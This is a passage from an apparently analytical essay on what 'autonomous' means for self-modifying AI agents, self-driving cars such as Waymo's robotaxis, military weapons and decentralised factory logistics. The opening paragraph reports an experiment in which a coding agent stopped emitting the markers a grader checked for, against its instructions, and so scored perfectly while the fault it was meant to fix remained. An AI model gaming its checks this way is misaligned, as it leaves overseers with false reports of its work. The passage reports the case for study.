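A fixed criterion can still stop measuring what it was supposed to measure. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to correct a fault in which the language model made up the results of tools it had never used. The agent's code put special markers in the record whenever it really used a tool. When the model invented a result, it tended to copy the markers into its own text, where the scoring program looked for them. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, although the fault remained.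 Its code no longer added the markers, which the instructions said to leave alone, so the scoring program had nothing to detect. This happened even though the scoring rule stayed the same and the agents could not see the code that checked for the fault.

Later systems can change more of themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also make the procedure for modifying themselves editable. As with Gransche's navigation system, we can still ask what criterion makes a revision an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits both systems with performance gains in several domains, so there must have been some measure of performance.

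Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could let the tasks evolve along with the agents. The criterion itself could then change, and improvement would no longer depend on a single objective. The developer would still have to decide how new tasks arise, but she might not be able to predict what her system would be good at.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a benchmark omits something people care about, such as safety, the system could get worse in that respect with every generation. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which ran in isolation while people monitored them. But 80 rounds of coding tests are weak evidence of how a self-modifying agent might drift during a year of work for customers.

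### Constraints on content and on form

We can also compare these systems by whether the constraints their developers build in determine the content of their behaviour or only its form (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, *Acceptable Misalignment*, 2026). For example, an instruction to stop at a red line determines content, while an instruction to practise whatever the system is improving at fastest determines only form, because it doesn't specify the activity.

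Systems for open-ended learning are near the form end, and van Lier and colleagues place them at their highest level of artificial autonomy. Such a system has no specific task except to keep learning as much as possible about its surroundings. Somebody still assigned that task, and van Lier and colleagues reserve the setting of final goals for human autonomy. They also say that this pure form is remote from most applied robotics, where people usually build a machine for a specific purpose. Open-ended learning can still be useful in an ordinary product, for instance one that operates in unfamiliar surroundings. The product's intended purpose then limits where it operates, but its developer cannot fully anticipate what it will learn there.

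The experiments suggest that developers can misjudge which kind of constraint they have imposed. When the coin was always at the right-hand end, an agent rewarded for reaching it could learn either to seek coins or to run right, even though the reward seems to determine the content of its goal. A radio could do well on Layzell's score, although the score seems to describe an oscillator. In both cases the developer had specified what would score well under certain conditions, but not what the system would do.

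Van Lier and colleagues conclude that developers cannot eliminate unwanted behaviour and should aim to make the remaining risk acceptable. That risk should be limited and justified, and people should be able to reassess it later. They compare this to our relations with animals. An owner cannot predict everything her dog will do, but she knows roughly what it is capable of and can put up a fence.

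### Fixed rules and unforeseen results

Those who consider machine autonomy a metaphor can point out that people wrote the formula for the tone circuit, the reward for the coin and the coding benchmarks. None of the systems could reject its criterion as bad, so all of them were heteronomous. The agent that removed its markers disobeyed an instruction, but only to raise its score on a measure somebody else had chosen. However, a heteronomous machine does not necessarily do what its developer wants. The CoinRun agent learned to go right and an evolved circuit became a radio, although nobody had asked for either.

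Engineers who measure how independently a system performs a task again have difficulty identifying the task. An evaluator who tested the CoinRun agent only on levels like those in training would have given it a high rating for the wrong task.

The trained agents had no more at stake than the chess robot, so none of them had a goal of its own in the demanding sense. Pask's iron threads are much simpler but a better candidate. They dissolved without current, and the current depended on how the device responded, so they were precarious in the way Di Paolo and Iizuka require. It is less clear whether they produced and maintained themselves as a distinct system, since a person controlled the current.

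On the relational view, it matters most that the researchers kept their authority over these systems and could use it to stop a run, inspect the results and rewrite the score. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the agent with the perfect score had done and found that the fault was still there. An operator who had seen only the scores would probably have chosen that agent.

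## What autonomy means in road vehicles

Road vehicles are a good first test of whether "autonomous" can have one meaning everywhere, because engineers, national parliaments and a UN forum have each defined self-driving vehicles. Their definitions depend on which parts of driving a person still has to do, though they differ on which parts those are. None of them requires the vehicle to have goals of its own.

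### Six levels of driving automation

The usual starting point is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, an American association of engineers, first issued it in 2014. In March 2026, a standards catalogue still listed the April 2021 edition as current.

The standard concerns the "dynamic driving task", which covers only some of a driver's decisions. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) use the traffic psychologist John Michon's division of these decisions into three levels. Pressing the pedals and turning the wheel are operational, overtaking, turning and stopping are tactical, and choosing the goal of the trip and the route is strategic. The dynamic driving task excludes the strategic level, so a car could perform the whole task without any choice about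 where it goes.

At Level 0 a person does all the sustained driving, though the car may still brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the driver has to supervise it and watch the road. A Level 2 system that temporarily does only one of them drops to Level 1, according to a UN rule on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

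From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can stop the car safely by itself, but it works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 system would be able to drive in any place or conditions that a competent person could.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of a draft UN rule, lists what a manufacturer must describe, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. A domain can be small. One EU approval rule on EUR-Lex covers vehicles that drive themselves only within a predefined area, along a fixed route or inside a parking facility.

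The level mostly indicates whether people have to pay attention, so a higher level does not imply a more capable car. An empty shuttle that drives slowly around one car park is at Level 4, while a Level 2 car might handle motorways across a continent. The level also depends on what the designers intended, so a Level 4 prototype remains at Level 4 while a safety driver sits behind the wheel during tests.

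### Why the standard avoids the word

J3016 advises against the term "autonomous" for three reasons. Roboticists had used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people gradually broadened it until it meant the same as "automated". The term also makes it unclear whether a vehicle depends on communication with anyone outside it, in which case "cooperative" is a better term. Finally, autonomy in law means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and their users' commands.

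So the engineers' own standard agrees with much of the argument that machine autonomy is a metaphor. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) reasons much as Gransche does and also recommends the name "automated driving". The standard does allow, however, that a driving system might be autonomous if it performed all its functions independently and self-sufficiently.

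### What the laws require

German legislators ignored this advice. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has recognised vehicles with an "autonomous driving function", which can drive without a driver inside a defined operating area. The Act also requires a "technical supervision", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it cannot continue by itself. Older provisions, from 2017, cover highly and fully automated cars, whose driver may look away but must stay ready to take over. Ferreira would call an autonomous vehicle under German law delegated, because somebody still holds a mandate over it.

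A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances it is intended for. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediately intervening in the driving.

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts on automated driving systems. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary, reports that such a system must be able to perform the entire driving task continuously. The texts distinguish features that need a "fallback user", who can resume control on request, from features that do not. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as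 well as a competent human. Manufacturers show this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, audited safety management and monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark.

The first text is a global technical regulation, which applies in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so. The second, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives them six months to object. If no more than one-fifth do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

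Autonomy has several meanings even within road vehicles. Suppose an employee in a control room watches the cameras of a single car for a whole trip, ready to stop it at once. Under the UK Act, the car is not travelling autonomously while she watches, though it could still pass the self-driving test if its design did not require her to. Under the German Act, its driving function can lawfully be called autonomous partly because she can stop the car. SAE would put the car at Level 4 if its designers meant it to operate without her.

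### Who decides what on a robotaxi trip

A passenger takes a robotaxi to the station, and on the way the car encounters a parked van, a badly lit junction and a school bus. By the time she arrives, several parties have made decisions about the trip.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to go, and where | The passenger |
| Which streets and hours the service covers | The operator, within what regulators allow |
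| Which route to take | The vehicle or the operator's dispatch software |
| When to pass the van, slow down or stop | The vehicle |
| How far to turn the wheel | The vehicle |
| What an unclear scene contains | The vehicle, or remote staff if it sends them a question |
| Which rule prevails when two conflict | The developer, usually in advance |

The developer and the operator can be the same company. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, develops its driving system, runs the service and owns the cars.

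Remote staff are the hardest to classify. J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle, as distinct from driving it remotely. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes how much can depend on such advice. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus.

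The vehicle performed the whole driving task, so it was still at Level 4. But it had correctly remained stopped until a person more than a thousand miles away gave it a wrong answer. Although that person formally only supplied a fact, the answer seems to have determined what the car did next.

Remote staff can also come closer to giving orders. Later that month in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a student who had run out between vehicles. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a remote assistant called the emergency services and then directed the car to move to the kerb.

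A car's level does not show how often it needs such help. A car that sent a question every mile and one that sent a question every month could both be at Level 4. Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to *Investigation*, a document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At that mileage, even one question per thousand miles would mean 2,000 questions a week, and somebody could answer any of them wrongly. An engineer's profile of the kind ALFUS recommends would include the rate of questions.

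The passenger gives up all the tactical and operational decisions, but she is not necessarily less autonomous. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that keeping control of driving decisions favours partial automation, whereas the freedom to live as one chooses can favour full automation. A blind passenger, for example, could not have driven anyway, and full automation lets her take trips that she could not otherwise take alone.

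### The school-bus recall

Waymo had recalled its software because of school buses before the Austin incident. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, one of its cars stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front and along the left side, passing the extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to stop cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

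Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority over getting out of the way. The update required no garage visits, and Waymo filed the recall in December.

The purpose of the cars does not seem to have changed. Waymo built them to carry passengers safely and lawfully, told its customers so, and treated the passing of buses as a defect. Both of the conflicting rules were Waymo's and were in place before August. A prediction changed, and that made one rule apply in a situation where nobody wanted it to. At most, the repair made the purpose more precise by settling which rule should prevail.

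This case is easier than the warehouse fleet because Waymo's engineers, not the cars, changed the software. The engineers could compare one release with the next.

It is less clear that the repair worked. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district complained that five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured it about software updates. Those five could have involved cars still waiting for the update. That cannot explain the incident in January, or what NHTSA reported in November 2026 when it opened a new inquiry into Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus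 stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. If some of them resemble the one in January, the update may have fixed the fault it targeted while cars kept passing buses for other reasons. Waymo has said it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). It also claims to be safer around school buses than human drivers. That is possible, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning, but one incident is not enough for a comparison.

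Repeated failure does not give the cars a new purpose either, but it does raise a question about the company's priorities. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools during arrival and dismissal until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused. No change to the driving software would settle how much risk is acceptable to keep the service running.

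### Roads, maps and people

Chris Tennant and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, argue in *The Attachments of "Autonomous" Vehicles* (2021) that the idea of a car driving itself hides everything the car is still attached to. They interviewed 50 developers, researchers and others with a stake in the technology. The attachments they describe include software and hardware, the behaviour of other road users, and the physical, social and economic infrastructure that supports driving. For example, a robotaxi may depend on people to update its detailed map and repaint lane markings.

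They found that developers dealt with attachments in three ways. Some treated them as problems that enough data would solve. Others accepted them as limits and planned to prepare one place at a time. A third group wanted to simplify the surroundings, for example by separating the cars from other traffic. The third approach affects people who never ride in the cars, since a city might have to rebuild a junction or tell pedestrians where they may cross.

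Engineers can reply that the definition already includes dependence on conditions, so pointing out that a Level 4 car needs a mapped city only repeats what Level 4 means. BSI's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2022), a British glossary entry adapted from J3016, defines a driving system by its ability to perform the driving task, whether or not it is limited to a particular operational design domain. Manufacturers covered by the UN rules will have to describe that domain.

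The reply works for roads and weather, but less well for people. An operational design domain can specify clear lane markings, but it does not make anyone responsible for painting them. The Austin incident happened on a clear morning, in daylight and on a dry road. A regulator could not have learned from a list of such conditions that the car's next move depended on an assistant in Michigan. The German Act partly accounts for this reliance on people by requiring a technical supervisor, and J3016 by recommending the term "cooperative" for vehicles that depend on others. Tennant and Stilgoe's criticism is therefore stronger against the word "autonomous" than against the engineers' definitions. A passenger would learn more than that word conveys from being told that her car drives without anyone watching it, on mapped streets in one city, and sometimes asks staff for help.

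## What autonomy means in weapons

Most definitions of autonomous weapons, like those of self-driving cars, depend on what a person still has to do. But a car's level depends on the whole driving task, whereas the military definitions mainly concern selecting a target and attacking it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon under most of these definitions if a person chooses every target, but a much simpler device can be one if it selects and attacks targets by itself.

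### What the definitions require

Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that an operator watches and can override still counts as autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do without the operator. The department issued the directive in 2012, and Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls the January 2023 version the directive's first major update.

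The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. They include certain "fire and forget" guided missiles, which may steer themselves all the way to the target once an operator has chosen it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It explains that after a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, a general description such as the heat and shape of a tank. The person may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

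The UN talks on these weapons use similar terms. In Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), lethal autonomous weapons are those that can select and engage targets "without human intervention in those functions". A weapon is therefore just as autonomous if a person chooses the area and hour of the attack, and it doesn't need to use AI. Campaigners for a treaty define these weapons in much the same way. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) refers to weapons that select and engage targets by processing sensor data rather than by human input.

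In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence used a much more demanding definition, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction" and to choose a course of action that would bring about a desired state. It also accepted that the system's individual actions might be unpredictable. Such a weapon would resemble a junior officer who is ordered to keep a bridge open and works out for himself what that involves. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* objects that this seems to require a degree of self-awareness close to general AI, and questions whether any state would want such a weapon. Even this definition does not require the weapon to have its own goals, since the intent it must understand is its commander's.

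In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions of autonomous weapons from states and organisations such as the ICRC and NATO. They found that the definitions emphasise different things and identified four that matter: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. In their own definition, an artificial agent can change its internal states to achieve a given goal in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change its rules for moving between these states. The agent is an autonomous weapon, whether or not people supervise it, if someone deploys it to exert physical force and it can identify, select or attack a target without another agent intervening.

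The word "or" makes Taddeo and Blanchard's definition broader than the American one in one respect. A system that identified targets by itself but left the decision to fire to a person could meet their condition, but it would not be autonomous under the directive.

### A mine, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

A pressure mine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. A ship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, is a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, a radar detects fast incoming objects, and the gun fires at those a computer classifies as threats. The crew can stop it but would often be too slow to approve each shot. A loitering munition circles over an area until there is a target, then crashes into it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for radar signals.

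| Definition | Pressure mine | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition that finds its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | No, because the directive leaves out mines | Yes, as a supervised autonomous weapon | Yes, unless its operator has already selected a specific group of targets |
| British definition of 2011 | No | No | No |
| Red Cross | Yes, in a rudimentary form | Yes | Yes |
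| UN talks | Arguably, though mines already have their own rules | Yes | Yes |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Doubtful, since it hardly does more than go off | Yes | Yes |

The mine is a hard case because it is unclear whether it selects anything. It has a sensor of a sort, and its threshold weight serves as a crude target profile, so it fits the wording of the functional definitions. But most people would call it automatic, like the thermostat. The American directive excludes mines by name, so the question does not arise under it.

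A sailor can change the gun's category by switching it to wait for her approval. It then no longer selects and engages targets without her, although its radar, computer and barrel are the same. The American definition covers weapons that *can* select and engage targets without an operator, so the gun presumably remains an autonomous weapon in either mode. The directive exempts supervised weapons of this kind from its additional senior review when they defend a crewed ship against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects, so an autonomous weapon is not always subject to the strictest procedure.

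Loitering munitions can make it unclear what counts as selecting a target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, which predates the 2023 revision, explains that the directive's rules for autonomous weapons do not apply to a munition that waits for the right moment to hit a target a person has chosen. The Harpy is a less clear case. According to WJLTA's *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), users commonly program specific objectives into it before launch, but it can then loiter for up to two and a half hours, so some of the outcome is not settled at launch.

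An operator who sends a Harpy against the three radars on a particular hill has probably selected a specific group of targets. If she sends it against any enemy radar that switches on within a large area, she has selected only a type of target, and the munition picks which radar to attack. Many cases fall between these two, and the definition sets no maximum size for a specific group, so two armies that accept the definition could classify the same launch differently.

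### Revisions in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had been publicly confirmed by the beginning of December, so it is unclear whether the definition has changed. Tan argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the definitions need only an update.

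The relevant UN treaty is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference from 16 November to early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. The experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but its wording could still change.

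### Whose purpose a weapon serves

In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a loitering munition to destroy radars. A state approves it for use against military radars, and a commander launches one to protect her aircraft during a raid. The munition detects a civilian airport's radar, which has a signal similar to a military radar's, and destroys it.

The munition did what its developer's target profile required. It didn't serve the commander's purpose, because her aircraft are no safer, and it acted outside the use that the state approved. Whether the munition worked therefore depends on whose purpose we mean. Like the warehouse fleet's availability score, the target profile is only a stand-in for the purpose, and a civilian radar can fit it too.

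American policy gives most weight to the commander's purpose, within limits that the state sets. The directive requires weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. This means, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. They must also determine that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. In the invented case, they would have to ask whether an airport was nearby.

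Developers have much less say over how the military uses their systems than they do under European product law, where a provider's statements determine a product's intended purpose. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military purposes. The AI company Anthropic wanted a contract guaranteeing that the American military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. Trump's June memorandum goes further and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

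In Ferreira's terms, the government wants to hold the mandate alone. That arrangement determines who has authority over the weapon, but the developer's decisions still affect what the weapon does. A state can forbid its supplier to change the target profile and still be unable to tell that the profile also matches airports.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments instead ask whether a weapon is under "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, now wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, along with autonomous weapons that target people.

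American policy does not require a person "in the loop" who must approve each attack, according to the Congressional Research Service. A commander can assess the situation, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate autonomously. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI does so while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Even if that is true, some of the department's other weapons might, because an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

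A person in the loop may have little control over the weapon. If she has three seconds to approve each target and sees only a marker on a screen, she cannot check the system's choice before she approves it.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account of meaningful human control, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or operation to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects.

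The munition in the invented case fails the first condition because it did not respond to the presence of civilians, which was a strong reason against the attack. A ship's gun far out at sea might meet both conditions even in automatic mode, because hardly anything except a missile would fit its profile there, and a trained crew would know this. In a busy harbour, the same gun might fail.

An autonomous weapon can therefore be under meaningful control, and a weapon that needs a person's approval for every shot can lack it. This distinction is useful to anyone who cares mainly about protecting civilians or about the responsibility gap, but it makes negotiation harder because diplomats would have to agree on which reasons a weapon must respond to, and how reliably. They can more easily agree on limits that make control likely, such as a maximum area, a maximum time in the air and a list of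 permitted targets.

### Weapons that go on learning

None of the official definitions above requires a weapon to learn. Taddeo and Blanchard say an autonomous weapon may be able to change its own rules, but they don't require it. Learning matters because it can make earlier tests out of date, as with the warehouse fleet.

American policy requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. According to the Congressional Research Service, the aim is to ensure that the weapon has kept its safety features and its ability to operate as intended. Like the EU's rules on substantial modification, this requirement protects the original purpose by default, because a learned change becomes part of what the weapon is for only if it passes the new tests.

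Some arithmetic shows how much testing this could take. Suppose a munition attacks no wrong target in n independent trials. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below p, we need

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

Testing for an error rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 trials. If the munition then revises how it recognises a radar, those trials are evidence about the earlier version. Engineers could reuse some of the evidence if they knew the revision affected only a small part of the system, but with a neural network they often cannot know this. A weapon that revised itself after every flight would need another 300 trials each time.

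The practical solution is to let the weapon collect data in service but not learn from it there. Engineers retrain the system at a base, test the new version and release it to every unit, much as Waymo released its school-bus update. But an enemy who finds a way to deceive the weapon can keep deceiving it until the next release. Armies that lose weapons this way will be tempted to let the others learn in the field.

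Legal review raises the same difficulty. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law in some or all circumstances, but it does not mention weapons that change themselves. The ICRC's guidance extends the duty to existing weapons when someone modifies them in a way that alters their function, but a learning weapon could become worse at telling ambulances from trucks without changing function. The United States is not a party to the protocol, though it reviews its weapons under its own rules.

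Recent American policy aims to shorten reviews. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. This is reasonable for a system that stays the same, but when a system learns, someone has to notice that it has changed before anyone can judge whether the change is material.

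The Pentagon may not monitor every AI system after deploying it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office asked 10 officials about 10 military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage this. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. But a rule that requires new tests after a weapon changes is of little use without monitoring, because a weapon that has learned something looks the same from the outside.

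The directive's senior review requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons in addition to the usual process, but it does not prohibit any type of weapon, as Lawfare points out. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of it in cases of urgent military need.

### How much a definition should demand

A functional definition of autonomy is useful because people who disagree about machine minds can still agree on it. A diplomat only has to ask whether a munition can pick a target and attack it after launch without a person's input, not whether it understands anything. An inspector could partly test this by cutting the radio link over a firing range and seeing whether the munition still attacks.

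Verification is harder outside the firing range. A software update could give a remotely controlled drone the ability to attack by itself the day after an inspection. The wreckage after a strike doesn't show whether a person approved it, and Anews notes that public information often leaves unclear how much humans were involved in an attack. The functional definition is still easier to verify than one based on understanding, because nobody has a test for understanding.

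Those who prefer a demanding definition can argue that the functional one covers too much. Navies have relied on automatic guns for decades, and few people consider them a new moral problem. If a treaty counted them as autonomous weapons, it would have to either ban an accepted defence or make so many exceptions that the category hardly mattered. A demanding definition excludes ordinary automation and focuses on machines whose choices their users could not foresee.

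None of the three weapons in the table meets the British definition of "autonomous", so a government could support a complete ban on autonomous weapons in that sense and still keep, sell and use all three. The law of war already requires the people who use them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, but a treaty that used the demanding British definition would add no rules for these weapons.

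The objection about automatic guns also has a good answer, which is that a treaty does not have to treat every weapon it defines in the same way. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and only to restrict the rest. Under such rules, a ship's gun could be an autonomous weapon and remain lawful. The functional definition is therefore the better choice for a treaty, provided that it only determines which weapons the rules apply to, and the rules determine which of those weapons are prohibited or restricted.

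The official definition may still apply to the wrong thing. Militaries increasingly use one program to find targets, another to rank them and a separate weapon to strike. Each component alone might not both select and engage targets, even if people contribute almost nothing to the sequence. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the whole sequence, or "kill chain", as a weapon system. This proposal is close to the relational view of autonomy, but it is meant to improve the official definition rather than replace it.

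Other critics would stop using "autonomous" for weapons altogether. Kunkel prefers "autoregulative", which avoids the suggestion critics dislike, that a weapon makes its own laws or could refuse an order. But a guided missile also regulates its own flight towards a target that its operator chose, so the word would not distinguish such missiles from weapons that choose their own targets. Negotiators would still have to specify that they meant selecting and attacking targets, and the choice of adjective would then matter little. An officer could avoid both words by reporting that she launched a munition at six o'clock and that for the next two hours it would attack any radar of four listed types inside a marked area without further approval from her.

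## What autonomy means in factories and logistics

Many production engineers use "autonomous" mainly when the software acting for individual parts, vehicles and machines settles questions as they arise, such as which machine will work on each part. If a central computer settled these questions the day before, they would call the factory automated rather than autonomous, even if it ran all night without a person in it. The usual definitions for cars and weapons depend on what a person still has to do, but this one depends on where in the system the decisions happen.

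### Replacing the central plan

From 2004 to 2012, researchers at the University of Bremen studied this kind of control in a programme on "autonomous cooperating logistic processes". Logistics networks are so complex that a central planner can hardly get all the information it needs, according to *SFB 637*, the programme's record at the German research funder DFG.

Kreowski (2018), in *Autonomie in technischen Systemen*, quotes the programme's definition of autonomous control as decentralised decision-making in "heterarchical" structures, where no central authority gives orders. The system's elements must interact and be able to make their own decisions, and its course must not be fully determined in advance. Windt, in *Achieving robustness via autonomous control*, defines autonomous control for a single object, such as a part or a crate, as the ability to process information, make a decision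 and carry it out. People still write the algorithms that define how each object decides.

In an invented example, a metal part needs drilling and can go to machine A or machine B. Its software estimates how long each machine would take to finish it:

T = W + p

where W is the work already waiting at the machine and p is the time the machine needs for this part, both in minutes. Machine A has 30 minutes of work waiting and needs 10 for the part, so T is 40. Machine B has 15 minutes waiting and needs 20, so T is 35, and the part goes to B. Just afterwards, a second part arrives that only B can drill, which takes 10 minutes.

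| Who sends the first part where | First part finished after | Second part finished after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own software, to B | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| A planner who knows about the second part, to A | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| A planner who does not know that A has just broken down for an hour, to A | 100 | 25 | 125 |

The well-informed planner is 15 minutes faster than the local rule, because the local rule sent the first part to B, which saved that part 5 minutes but delayed the second part by 20. The badly informed planner is 45 minutes slower. Local decisions are therefore most useful when conditions change faster than a planner can learn about them.

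Researchers in the Bremen programme reported that logistic performance improved in simulations when they increased the level of autonomous control. But a simulation requires assumptions about how often machines fail and how soon a central planner receives word of a failure. As the example shows, those assumptions can determine which method performs better.

### Rules for the units, a goal for the whole

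Kreowski, a computer scientist whose group took part in the programme, describes the group's mathematical model of such systems. A "community of autonomous units" consists of an initial environment, a set of units, a condition on how they cooperate, and a goal. The environment is a graph, a network of points and connections that might represent machines and the routes between them. Each unit has rules for changing the environment near it and a condition that controls when it applies them. The units apply their rules, in turn or at the same time, until they reach the goal.

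A unit is autonomous in this model because other units cannot directly influence whether it applies a rule, though they can influence it indirectly by changing the environment. In the drilling example, the first part makes the second wait by occupying the machine the second part needs, without ordering it to wait. The goal belongs to the community, so the rules of a single unit need not include it.

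Kreowski finds much the same pattern in other models, including those that imitate ant colonies or flocks of birds. Their components follow given rules according to the state of their immediate surroundings. Some also learn, but they change their rules only when the change looks more promising by criteria that someone set beforehand.

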